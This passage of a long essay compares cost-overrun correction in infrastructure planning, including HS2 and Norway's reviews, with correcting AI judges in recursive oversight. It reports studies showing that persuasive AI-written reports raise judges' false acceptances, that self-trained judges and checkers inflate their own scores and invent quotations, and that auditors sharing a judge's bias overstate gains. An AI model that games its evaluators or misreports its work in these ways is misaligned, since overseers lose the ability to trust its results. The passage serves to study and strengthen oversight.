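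Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent and would pick the same wrong answer on a little over 1 per cent, so they would agree on about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.4. A score of 0 would mean they agreed only as often as independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

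Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent, so the judge overestimated the Qwen model by 30 percentage points and the Llama model by 16. An amplified overseer whose assistants are copies of the model under review would be an extreme case of similarity between judge and judged.

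A judge's own mistakes can also make it too harsh. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right. The judge marks 5 of those wrong because its own answers were wrong, but marks 9 of the model's wrong answers right because they match its own mistakes, so it scores the model at 64. A stronger model gets 90 right. The judge marks 15 of those wrong and 3 shared mistakes right, so it scores this model at 78.

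Kim and colleagues found this pattern in leading models used as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This counts against the argument for optimism, because amplified oversight is meant for AI systems more capable than their overseers. The finding applies less to a judge who can recognise a good answer she couldn't have produced, as AI assistance is supposed to help her do. A judge can also underrate a model overall and still accept some of its wrong answers. In the example, the judge underrates the stronger model by 12 points but passes 3 of its 10 mistakes.

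*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent at a correlation of 0.2. The paper puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two sensible forecasters who both say 50 per cent will miss by the same amount whatever happens. The models tended to miss in the same direction as one another, which is evidence of correlation but not of optimism.

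### Fewer verdicts at a time

Akinwande and colleagues tested whether an AI judge does better with part of a list of criteria than with all of it. In one arm, a single run of the judge gave a verdict on every criterion. In the second, which they call sharding, separate runs of the same judge each received the whole piece of work but only some of the criteria. A third arm gave the single run as much computing as all the separate runs together, to check that any benefit didn't come just from more computing.

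They scored agreement with human experts on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

| Work and judge | All criteria in one run | One run with equal computing | Criteria split between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to replicate AI research, 116 criteria (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal documents (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

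The gain from splitting the list was large for the longest list and small for the legal documents. On the clinical trials, splitting helped the weakest model but not two stronger ones, which could apparently handle 22 questions at once. Splitting also made no difference when a judge could check each item by reading it, as with a batch of unrelated code changes. On the replication attempts, a mid-range model with a split list agreed with the experts more (0.75) than a stronger model with the full list (0.68).

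Splitting the criteria as finely as possible did not work best. In one test, judging criteria in groups of 32 gave higher agreement (0.86) than judging one criterion per run (0.73), which also required the judge to read about 23 times as much text. Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking single criteria into smaller checks, which is closer to what recursive oversight does. This helped on one dataset, but in most of their tests it either gave no benefit or reduced agreement.

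Agreement scores, like accuracy, don't show which way judges err, but the study also recorded this. In an audit that required judges to give their evidence, overloaded judges wrongly marked 74 to 88 per cent of the satisfied criteria as unmet and missed almost no real failures. They reported leaving about three-quarters or more of their decisions unchecked. Having to cite evidence may itself have made them more likely to reject. Even so, overloaded judges evidently don't always err towards approval.

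The bias reversed when the work came with a report arguing that it met every criterion. The researchers let an AI write several such reports about the same work and submit the one the judge received best. On one replication attempt, this raised the judge's false acceptances from 8 to 30 per cent of the unmet criteria. When they split the list of criteria, the figure was 4 per cent. Akinwande and colleagues think an overloaded judge relies on surface cues for the criteria it hasn't examined, rejecting them by default but accepting them if the presentation is favourable enough.

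If that is right, the direction of an overseer's errors depends partly on who writes the report she reads. The write-ups that Epoch AI examined were favourable though no one had asked for that. Training an AI to win a judge's approval would select for favourable presentation, much as this experiment did.

Splitting the list gave less protection against reports that made a persuasive case on each criterion separately. On the legal documents, such reports raised false acceptance from 33 to 51 per cent, and splitting reduced it only to 40 per cent. Adding an AI that argued against each claim reduced it to 16 per cent. But in a harder test, where the author could keep rewriting the reports to target whatever the judge still rejected, this defence wrongly rejected 24 to 31 per cent of the satisfied criteria.

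### Choosing the parts

All the judges in the sharding study worked from lists that people had already written. The comparison shows how to divide a list among judges, but it doesn't test whether scoring by a list is better than judging the work as a whole, or whether the list contains the right things.

Few studies have compared rubrics directly with whole-answer scoring, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) studied agreement between three leading AI judges. The judges ranked 32 models almost identically but agreed much less about individual answers, and least consistently about the best ones. Giving them the same rubric structure restored 62 per cent of their total agreement. Judges using a rubric can therefore look reliable partly because they share its structure. Such agreement doesn't show whether their scores are accurate,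 or whether they tend to be too high or too low.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model is better evidence of the direction of bias, because judges mostly preferred it to the original only when they used the rubric. But the model was trained to score well on that rubric, and a rubric not used in training might not have this bias.

Letting an AI choose the parts can be a problem even without such training. GPT-4 suggested questions to half of Recchia's participants, which in effect split the check into parts. For the 12 wrong answers, experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every wrong answer had at least one useful question, but participants had to find it among six with about 20 minutes to spend.

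In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that divide a task and pass the pieces to copies of themselves. Before handing over a piece, the agent writes a rubric for judging the result, so that it can't fit the criteria to the result afterwards. Rubrics from an untrained agent helped little. Lyu and colleagues then trained the agent to write rubrics that scored successful attempts above failed ones, using a separate check to determine which had succeeded. Agents that learned from these rubrics did better than agents that learned directly from a judge's verdicts. They measured success at the task, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of score was too generous.

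They relied on the separate check because the same model writes the rubric and does the work. They warned that training the model on its own success scores for both tasks could let the rubric and the work adapt to each other, which would raise scores without improving the work.

They also pointed out that an agent can be rewarded for solving its sub-tasks even if it chose the wrong ones. For example, an agent asked to find out why a program is slow could set itself five questions about memory use and answer them all correctly, when the cause is the network. Every leaf judgement would be favourable and accurate, but the agent would not have found the cause.

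Lyu and colleagues address this by giving credit for a division of labour only when the whole task succeeds. If a task is eventually split into ten smallest pieces and one delegation covered four of them, that delegation receives a credit of 0.4 if the run succeeds and nothing if it fails. The method doesn't check whether the pieces were needed, so a pointless sub-task in a successful run still receives credit. It also requires someone to know whether the whole task succeeded. In their experiments the environment provided that information, but an overseer who splits up a research report does so because she has no other way to find out.

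## How past outcomes are used to correct project estimates

Reference class forecasting corrects a new estimate using the record of how far off past estimates were. It is the main way planners apply the outside view. The British government made it compulsory for large projects in 2003, and Denmark soon followed.

### Working out an uplift

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of finished projects similar to the new one. For each project, she divides the actual cost by the estimated cost, so an overrun of 30 per cent gives a ratio of 1.3. She then sorts the projects from the smallest overrun to the largest.

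Next, whoever is paying decides what chance of an overrun to accept. If the council will accept a 20 per cent chance, the forecaster finds the percentage overrun that 80 per cent of the past projects stayed within and raises the new estimate by that amount, which is called the uplift.

The UK government's 2020 figures cover 355 railways, including light rail. The median overrun was 19 per cent, and four-fifths overran by 60 per cent or less. The consultants who compiled the figures measured overruns from the full business case, the stage at which a government decides to build. The council in the earlier example first planned its tram line at £200 million and later voted to build it at £280 million. If neither figure included a contingency, the uplifts are as follows.

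| Stage | Estimate | Budget with a 50% chance of being enough | Budget with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outline | £200 million | £238 million (+19%) | £442 million (+121%) |
| Decision to build | £280 million | £333 million (+19%) | £448 million (+60%) |

The imaginary line cost £310 million, so either budget at the decision to build would have covered it. But the larger one would have tied up £138 million that the council could have spent elsewhere.

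A ministry that builds a hundred railways will care more about the average overrun, which was 30 per cent. If it added the 19 per cent uplift to every estimate, half the projects would stay within budget, but the ministry would overspend by about 9 per cent in total because a few would go far over. The consultants therefore recommend using the average for economic appraisals. However, they left the most extreme projects out of that average to avoid enormous uplifts, so it is too low to cover the full cost of overruns.

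The uplifts for first outlines look less reliable. They seem to have the least evidence behind them, although early estimates need the most correction. For railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT and trains, the 80 per cent uplift is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the first outline than at the decision to build. Separate records for six kinds of project are unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultants probably applied one adjustment to all of them. The median uplift is the same at both stages, although about half of Sweden's estimates grew by more than 20 per cent between the first plan and the go-ahead.

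### Learning from errors instead of costs

The tram estimator already used the costs of past projects to price her track and stations. Reference class forecasting instead uses the errors in past projects' estimates.

Errors in past estimates, like the final costs of comparable projects, reflect forgotten parts, mismatched platforms, skewed costs and even the selection effect, without anyone having to name them.

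But she can be misled if she doesn't know why past estimates were wrong. The ratios depend on both the past estimators' skill and the projects' difficulty. If she works from a checklist that her predecessors lacked, she will forget less than they did, and the uplift will partly correct mistakes she hasn't made. If she has already added a contingency, the uplift will count the same risks twice, so the consultants apply it only to the bare estimate. They also recommend relying more on a risk analysis of the parts as the design becomes settled. If its result differs greatly from the uplift's, they recommend treating the gap as a sign that the planners may have misunderstood the risks.

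### British projects after 2003

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 transport projects whose planners had to follow the British rule. Each project cost more than $100 million, gained approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 per cent. For the period before the rule, Park used a study that the Treasury commissioned in 2002, in which 50 large public projects had overrun by an average of 38 per cent.

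The rule probably achieved less than this comparison suggests. The earlier study covered public projects in general, but 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. Roads in Flyvbjerg's 2002 sample overran by about 20 per cent. If that is the fairer starting point, the improvement was about 15 percentage points rather than 33. Park's average overrun of 5 per cent is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because individual projects varied so much.

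Park also counted contingency as part of the estimate. That makes sense for checking whether budgets were adequate, but it means larger budgets alone could explain the whole improvement. If a project costs £138 million, raising its budget from £100 million to £131 million cuts the overrun from 38 to 5 per cent, even if nobody has estimated any part more accurately or built it more cheaply. A finance ministry would still find the larger budget more useful.

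Estimates might have improved over these years without the rule, so Park also examined 68 American projects from the same period whose planners had used computer simulations but no reference classes. The American budgets were supposed to have a 70 per cent chance of being enough, but 53 per cent of the projects stayed within them. In Britain the target was 50 per cent, and 62 per cent of the projects stayed within budget.

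This is better evidence than the comparison with 2002, because most projects in both countries were roads and the years were the same. Other differences between the countries could still explain some of the gap. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of certainty, the difference in average overruns was statistically significant for all projects together (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09).

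The British errors also varied more than the American ones, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27, and one project overran by 176 per cent. An uplift raises every estimate in a class by the same percentage, so it can remove the average error but cannot identify which projects will go wrong.

### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway has relied more on having outsiders question each estimate. *Background and history*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, traces the scheme to a review of 11 government projects that finished in 1999. From 2000, consultants hired by the finance ministry had to check the cost estimates of large projects before parliament approved the money. A second check now comes earlier, before the government decides what kind of project to pursue. Under the Norwegian government's *The State Project Model*, the total budget is normally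 the amount that has an 85 per cent chance of being enough, minus the value of items that the project could drop if necessary.

Results have been good. Concept (2025), a Norwegian research programme on public projects, compared the final costs of 94 projects with targets that were meant to have an even chance of being enough. The projects cost 4.4 per cent more than their targets on average, and 41 per cent cost less. About half should have cost less if the targets were accurate, so a little optimism may have remained. The average would probably be slightly above the target even with accurate targets, because costs are skewed upwards.

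Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) studied the scheme's effect on Norwegian roads in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, and Eliasson describes the reduction in overruns as radical. But he also cites an earlier study by Odeck in which overruns fell after Norway reorganised its road agency and made contractors compete more, so the outside reviews may not account for the whole reduction.

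The scheme also did not stop costs from growing during early planning, before the final check. According to the presentation *Norwegian state project model*, this remained a problem, and the government introduced new controls in 2017. Planners now receive a cost target at the first check, and they must log every change to the project and take large changes to the Cabinet.

### Trials against other methods

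In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results. In one of the larger trials, Bayram and Al-Jibouri used three-quarters of a set of 420 public buildings in Turkey as the reference class, calculated uplifts from it and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made the forecasts more accurate and worked best on estimates made before the design stage. Regression and similar statistical methods did better on later estimates.

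Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting beat both simulation and a standard method of projecting final costs from spending so far, but only when the past projects in the class closely resembled the one being estimated. It worked best with past projects by the same company. The UK government's consultants say this trial covered 56 projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues say it covered one, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

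Several other studies found less benefit. Fridgeirsson looked at 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no pressing reason to switch, since the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed one Danish megaproject and concluded that the method had not improved its estimates. In Australia, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic got more accurate results from a method that estimates each component's risk from past project data. Their sample for that method was small and contained different kinds of project, but the result suggests that estimating by parts can do well if the range for each part comes from real records.

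The method has also helped people forecast political events. In a study of 399 forecasters, Chang and colleagues found that training in probability improved accuracy, and that the most useful part was learning to use comparison classes and past frequencies.

### Which projects count as similar

The uplift depends heavily on which past projects are in the reference class. Flyvbjerg reported in 2008 that a railway needed an uplift of 40 per cent for an even chance of staying within budget. The UK government's 2020 figure was 19 per cent, after its rail class grew from the 46 projects in the 2004 guidance to 355. The 18 British railways in the larger class give only 12 per cent. For the same £280 million tram line, these uplifts produce budgets of £392 million, £333 million and £314 million.

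The consultants also had data on 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, but excluded them all. They had a good reason, since most were maintenance or small improvements and the median cost was £650,000. Still, someone else could have chosen to include some of them. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest testing how much the result varies when different managers choose the reference class.

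Defenders can reply that all three classes would raise the estimate. Even the smallest uplift would have covered the tram line's final cost of £310 million, while the uncorrected estimate fell £30 million short. The choice of class is more worrying when the person making it wants a particular answer. It would help to write down what counts as a similar project before looking at any overruns, and to have someone outside the project choose the class.

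A narrower class of past projects is more relevant but smaller, as Servranckx and colleagues found when they matched 52 projects on more and more characteristics. Small classes are an especially poor guide to how large overruns can get. The consultants regard 20 projects as the minimum, but a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of the worst 5 per cent. In the class of 18 British railways, the 80 per cent uplift depends largely on the four worst overruns.

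Even a large reference class can miss some of the worst outcomes, because it contains only finished projects. Park's sample also left out cancelled projects and those still under construction. Critics point out that past overruns can't reveal kinds of trouble that have never happened before, but those overruns do include the cost of problems that earlier planners didn't foresee.

### Planners who expect the correction

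If the council's planners want a budget of £280 million and know that the ministry will add 19 per cent, they can submit an estimate of £235 million, which the uplift will raise to about £280 million. Most trials can't detect this, because researchers applied the uplifts afterwards to estimates made by people who didn't expect them to be adjusted.

The method adjusts for such cheating, but slowly. If the line costs £333 million, its recorded overrun against £235 million will be 42 per cent, which will raise the uplift for later projects. But the overrun can be recorded only after the line opens, perhaps ten years later, and the next planners can respond by submitting an even lower figure.

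Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that reference class forecasting had little potential where political motives were the main cause of bad estimates. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park in 2015 that it should work there too if an independent agency applied it, because it relies directly on past results. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, but the study didn't measure how much planners misrepresented costs before or after 2003. Even an independent agency that chooses the reference class honestly can receive an estimate that planners have already lowered.

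A larger budget may also encourage people to spend more. Contractors and local politicians who know about a £50 million reserve will find uses for it, and the higher cost then seems to confirm that the project needed the uplift. Norway's approach offers some protection because it sets a target well below the total budget, so a manager who spends the reserve visibly misses the target. Park's figures suggest that managers don't always spend whatever they have, because half of the British projects finished at least 4.8 per cent below budget, though they might have cost even less with smaller budgets.

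### The wrong projects at the right price

Eliasson objects that a uniform uplift leaves the ranking of projects in a class unchanged, which would be a problem even if everyone used uplifts honestly. Suppose tram line A promises £1.50 of benefits for every pound spent and line B promises £1.30. Raising both cost estimates by 30 per cent reduces these figures to £1.15 and £1.00, so A still looks better. If A's estimate left out an expensive tunnel, the council will still choose the wrong line, although its budget will be more realistic.

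Uplifts can still change decisions by showing that neither line is worth building, or by changing how projects from different classes rank against each other. The average uplift at the decision to build is 30 per cent for railways but 22 per cent for roads, so a road with an estimated benefit of £1.42 per pound spent moves from just behind line A to just ahead of it.

Rejecting more projects isn't always an improvement. Jenkins and colleagues examined 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that reference class forecasting would have prevented some that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the economic results overall. Telling good projects from bad ones requires better information about each project and a government willing to cancel those that turn out badly, which is the remedy Eliasson recommends.

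### HS2

The British rule covers every Department for Transport project above £5 million, including High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham. When the main work began in 2020, the department expected the line to cost between £35 billion and £45 billion in 2019 prices. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) puts the comparable figure in May 2026 at between £70.9 billion and £82.2 billion, so any allowance for optimism in the 2020 estimate was much too small.

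The standard uplift might not have been enough either. Even if the 2020 estimate had included no contingency, adding 60 per cent would have raised it to only £56 billion to £72 billion. The 121 per cent uplift for a first outline would have covered the increase, and it may have been more suitable, since HS2's chief executive concluded in 2025 that construction had started too soon.

One project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80 per cent chance of being enough, so a single railway's overrun doesn't discredit the method. But a government can't rely on savings elsewhere to offset an overrun as large as HS2's. The 107 British and American projects in Park's study were worth about $91 billion in total, and HS2 alone will now cost more than that, before any adjustment for inflation.

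Leaving out inflation, HS2 Ltd, the government company building the line, attributes about half of the cost increase to underestimates of the time and money needed, a third to inefficient work, and a sixth to necessary works missing from the original plans. The National Audit Office did not audit these calculations. More careful pricing of the listed parts could have corrected only the underestimates. A reference class of earlier railways partly accounts for all three causes, because those projects also had forgotten works and slow construction.

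In current terms, the official estimate is £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, and HS2 Ltd is aiming for £93.2 billion. These figures count past spending at the prices paid and future work at 2025 prices, so they leave out future inflation. In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, the transport secretary accepted the revised costs on the government's behalf (Alexander, 2026). The notice for the Public Accounts Committee's September hearing, *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), gave the same upper figure. The estimate remains uncertain, and HS2 Ltd doesn't expect a firm baseline until spring 2027.

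A realistic estimate could have stopped the project in 2020. The Department for Transport calculates that if it had known these costs then, it would have expected only 30 to 40 pence of benefits for every pound spent. It has nevertheless decided to finish the line. It can't recover the £46.8 billion it had spent by March 2026, some of it on a northern section that the government later cancelled. Counting only the costs still to come, and allowing for what cancellation would cost, it now expects between £1.50 and £6.40 of benefits per pound, which supports finishing the line.

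The full line should open between 2040 and 2043, and until then HS2 can't be part of any reference class of finished projects.

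## Correcting the verdicts of recursive AI evaluation

Reference class forecasting corrects a cost estimate by how far off past estimates were. An overseer could correct an AI judge similarly, by giving it work whose quality she already knows, counting its mistakes, and using the counts to adjust its verdicts on new work. The fourth premise is that such corrections are missing or weaker in oversight. They aren't missing, because statisticians have long had a formula for them and researchers have tried it on AI judges. Whether they are weaker depends mostly on how closely the work used to test the judge resembles the new work.

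### From the pass rate to the true share

Suppose an AI judge passes 90 per cent of a large batch of work. On known cases it accepted 96 per cent of the correct work and 75 per cent of the incorrect work, which makes it about as lenient as most of the judges of programming feedback described earlier. The share of the batch that is really correct is

share correct = (pass rate − false-acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for correct work − false-acceptance rate)

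Here that is 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71 per cent. Of 1,000 pieces, 714 would be correct. The judge would pass 686 of those and 214 of the 286 incorrect ones, for a total of 900.

If the judge accepted 80 per cent of incorrect work instead of 75, the same pass rate would mean that only about 63 per cent was correct. Because this judge accepts good and bad work at similar rates, a small mistake about its error rates causes a large mistake about quality. With a judge that accepts only 10 per cent of incorrect work, a five-point mistake about that rate would move the answer by less than half a point. The correction is therefore least reliable for judges that accept good and bad work at similar rates, and these are also the judges that need it most.

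Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and pointed out that whether a judge overrates or underrates a batch of answers depends on how many of them are correct. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones overrates any batch that is less than 75 per cent correct and underrates any batch above that. The more lenient judge in the example would overrate any batch that is less than 95 per cent correct.

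Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes to measure its error rates. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models evaluated, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

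With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using. In the example, using the judge with 100 known correct and 100 known incorrect cases would estimate the true share to within about 17 points either way, while having experts check 200 pieces from the batch would estimate it to within about 6. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where using human labels to correct a judge worked no better than estimating directly from those labels for any of the seven judges they examined. Correcting GPT-4.1-mini did work better than the direct estimate on an easier set of tasks.

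An overseer of advanced AI uses the judge on work that nobody can check directly. The cases with known answers that she uses to correct its verdicts must therefore come from other work, and the correction depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates on both kinds of work.

The formula allows the share of correct work to differ between the known cases and the new ones, but prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, usually doesn't. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge's average is from the truth on known cases and shifts the new average by the same amount. If half the known cases were correct, the judge in the example would pass 85.5 per cent of them, 35.5 points too many. Subtracting 35.5 points from its 90 per cent pass rate on the new cases would give 54.5 per cent, but the true share is 71 per cent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected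 Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these methods also commonly assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label. An overseer who sent experts only the cases that looked suspicious would need one of the newer versions that relax this assumption.

### Carrying a correction to another system

A judge's error rates can change with the system it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares how two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For Gemma the gap was only 9 points, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

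| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts favoured Qwen, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference got the direction right, and it exaggerated Gemma's lead. Even in mathematics, where the judge's error rates for the two models were closer, the shared correction turned a near tie into an apparent nine-point lead for Qwen. Fiedler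 recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found the same problem with AI agents. It measured each judge's error rates on one agent's work and used them to correct the judge's verdicts on another's. The correction raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points and made 58 per cent of 180 comparisons less accurate. Judging more tasks wouldn't have helped, because *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that a larger sample reduces noise but not a judge's systematic distortion.

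This is a problem for the most natural plan, which is to measure a judge's error on today's models and apply the correction to their successors. A planner who uses an uplift taken from other projects runs a similar risk, but she eventually finds out whether it was right.

### Auditors who share the judge's bias

Laboratories often check an AI judge with another AI judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out when to trust such a check. They studied systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. A development judge scores each change, and the system keeps those that score well. Afterwards, an audit grader measures how much the final system improved on the original, ideally on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

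In this model, a development score is the sum of true quality, a systematic bias b (such as a preference for long or plausible answers), and noise. The audit score is the sum of true quality, λ × b, and the audit's own noise. The coefficient λ measures how much of the development judge's bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the same judge does both jobs in the same way.

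Their proposition on coupled audits assumes that the audit's own noise averages zero for every system that the process might choose. On average, the audit then overstates the improvement by

λ × (bias in the final system's score − bias in the original system's score)

If training has raised the bias by 20 points and λ is 0.5, the audit will show 10 points of improvement that didn't happen. The error also accumulates over successive changes. At the same λ, ten accepted changes that each raise the bias by at least one point will inflate the audit by at least 5 points. Using fresh tasks doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from the grader.

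An overseer can't estimate λ from two graders alone. Suppose the development judge and the audit grader both report a gain of 20 points. The system may really have improved by 20 points, or it may not have improved at all and both graders were misled in the same way. To tell these apart, the overseer needs a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias. If the development judge reports a gain of 30 points, the audit grader 20 and the reference grader 10, then the development judge's bias grew by 20 points and the audit grader shares half of that increase.

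Chen and colleagues suggest three kinds of reference: a test that a computer can run, a panel of experts shown to agree with one another, or a fixed set of labelled cases. A judge from another company may not be independent enough, since there is evidence that unrelated models make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou in which a model trained against its own verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the wrong answers.

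Another of their examples shows that one coupled grader can change the result of a comparison. A self-improving system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine wrote mathematical proofs, and the panel that scored them included the system's own grader. The system beat a version designed by people when that grader was on the panel, but the two scored about the same without it, at 4.03 and 4.08.

The proposition describes what happens if the errors add up in this simple way, and Chen and colleagues don't estimate how large λ usually is. The proposition is still directly relevant to amplified oversight, where copies of the model under review may do much of the checking.

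### Where known answers come from

An overseer can create her own reference by planting flaws. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of planted errors that the second team misses directly measures false acceptance. That team must also review sound papers in the same way, to show how often it raises false alarms.

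Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate depends on how easy real errors are to find compared with planted ones, which can't be determined from the counts alone. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones. If they are equally likely to find a real error, there were about 50 real errors and 10 remain. If they are only half as likely to find a real error, there were about 100 and 60 remain.

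Showing that an error rate is very low also takes many planted flaws. A review that catches all 50 planted flaws could still have a false-acceptance rate of about 6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a review would have to catch about 3,000 planted flaws without missing any.

A different approach uses tasks that experts can check but the overseer can't. Recchia's freelancers were in this position when they judged answers about surgery and contract law. Researchers can compare the overseer's verdicts with the experts' answers to measure how often she is wrong, and test whether a method such as debate makes her more accurate. This puts the overseer in a realistic position, but it can't include work beyond every expert, which is the work amplified oversight is ultimately for.

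Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that scientists finished after a model's training data ends. The model receives the notes, code and intermediate documents from a real project and continues the work. Researchers then compare its conclusions with the scientists' findings, although those may also be wrong. Such cases contain the difficult judgements that short test questions leave out, but they are scarce because every new model has seen more recent research. Bowkis and colleagues recommend weaker models with older training data for some of these experiments, which increases the supply of cases but makes the results less relevant to stronger models.

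Cases with known answers, whatever their source, should test the whole verdict as well as its parts. Suppose the overseer planted the earlier mismatch, in which the data has blank cells and the code reads them as zeros. She would discover that no assistant was responsible for checking that the data and code fit together. Testing whole verdicts is the closest equivalent to the planners' record of final costs.

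The same tests would help with Irving's debate scheme, which needs an upper limit on the share of questions a human judge gets wrong. They could show that a proposed limit is too low, but a limit that passes might still be too low for questions unlike the ones tested.

### Knowing when to stop

Known cases can be useful for more than adjusting scores. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of them to decide when to stop training an AI judge that was learning from its own verdicts.

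The judge was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked answers against a list of rules and explained its reasoning. A copy of the judge scored that reasoning from 0 to 4, and the score was the judge's only reward. After every training step, the copy received the judge's new weights, so the judge and its checker changed together.

In an early version, the checker gave its verdicts in the same yes-or-no format as the judge, and training made both say yes more often. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed at 73 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the checker shared the judge's bias almost completely. Changing the checker's output to a single mark removed most of the problem.

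The known cases consisted of 100 prompts with about 250 difficult rules. An AI made the first set of labels and people then verified them. The labels never entered the reward. Every ten steps, Liu and colleagues used them to measure the judge's accuracy, A, and the checker's average error as a fraction of the scale, e. They combined the two in an index:

V = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

The checker's error counts double because training compares pairs of marks, and either mark can be wrong. The version of the judge from step 130 of 200 was kept because the index peaked there.

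Accuracy on the known cases would have been misleading on its own. It rose from 60.8 per cent before training to 73.7 per cent at step 130 and 75.9 per cent at step 200, but the checker began to get worse after step 130. The checker gave marks of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify them, so the self-assessment became too favourable. When the judge applied the full list of rules to the same 100 prompts, its accuracy fell from 95.3 per cent at step 130 to 89.7 per cent at the end.

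Liu and colleagues also tested the judge on four outside sets of tasks that they hadn't used to choose when to stop training. At step 130, it was better than the untrained model on all four. At step 180, where its accuracy on the known cases was highest, it was better on only two.

The evidence for this index is weaker than these results suggest. Its value at the peak was 0.742, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.685 to 0.797. The published accuracy and error at step 200 imply a value of about 0.70, which is inside that interval. With a second model, Gemma, choosing a step by accuracy alone gave the same result as using the index. The study does show that a small set of verified cases can reveal a decline that does not appear in the system's own scores, provided the overseer measures the checker as well as the judge.

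### The chance that the argument is unsound

Besides correcting for judges' errors, an overseer can correct for the possibility that a whole safety argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on very small risks of very large disasters that uses the Large Hadron Collider as its main example. If an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the risk only if the argument is sound. Its theory, model or arithmetic could be mistaken, and the chance of that is usually far greater than one in a billion.

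The full risk is

risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(unsound) × risk if unsound

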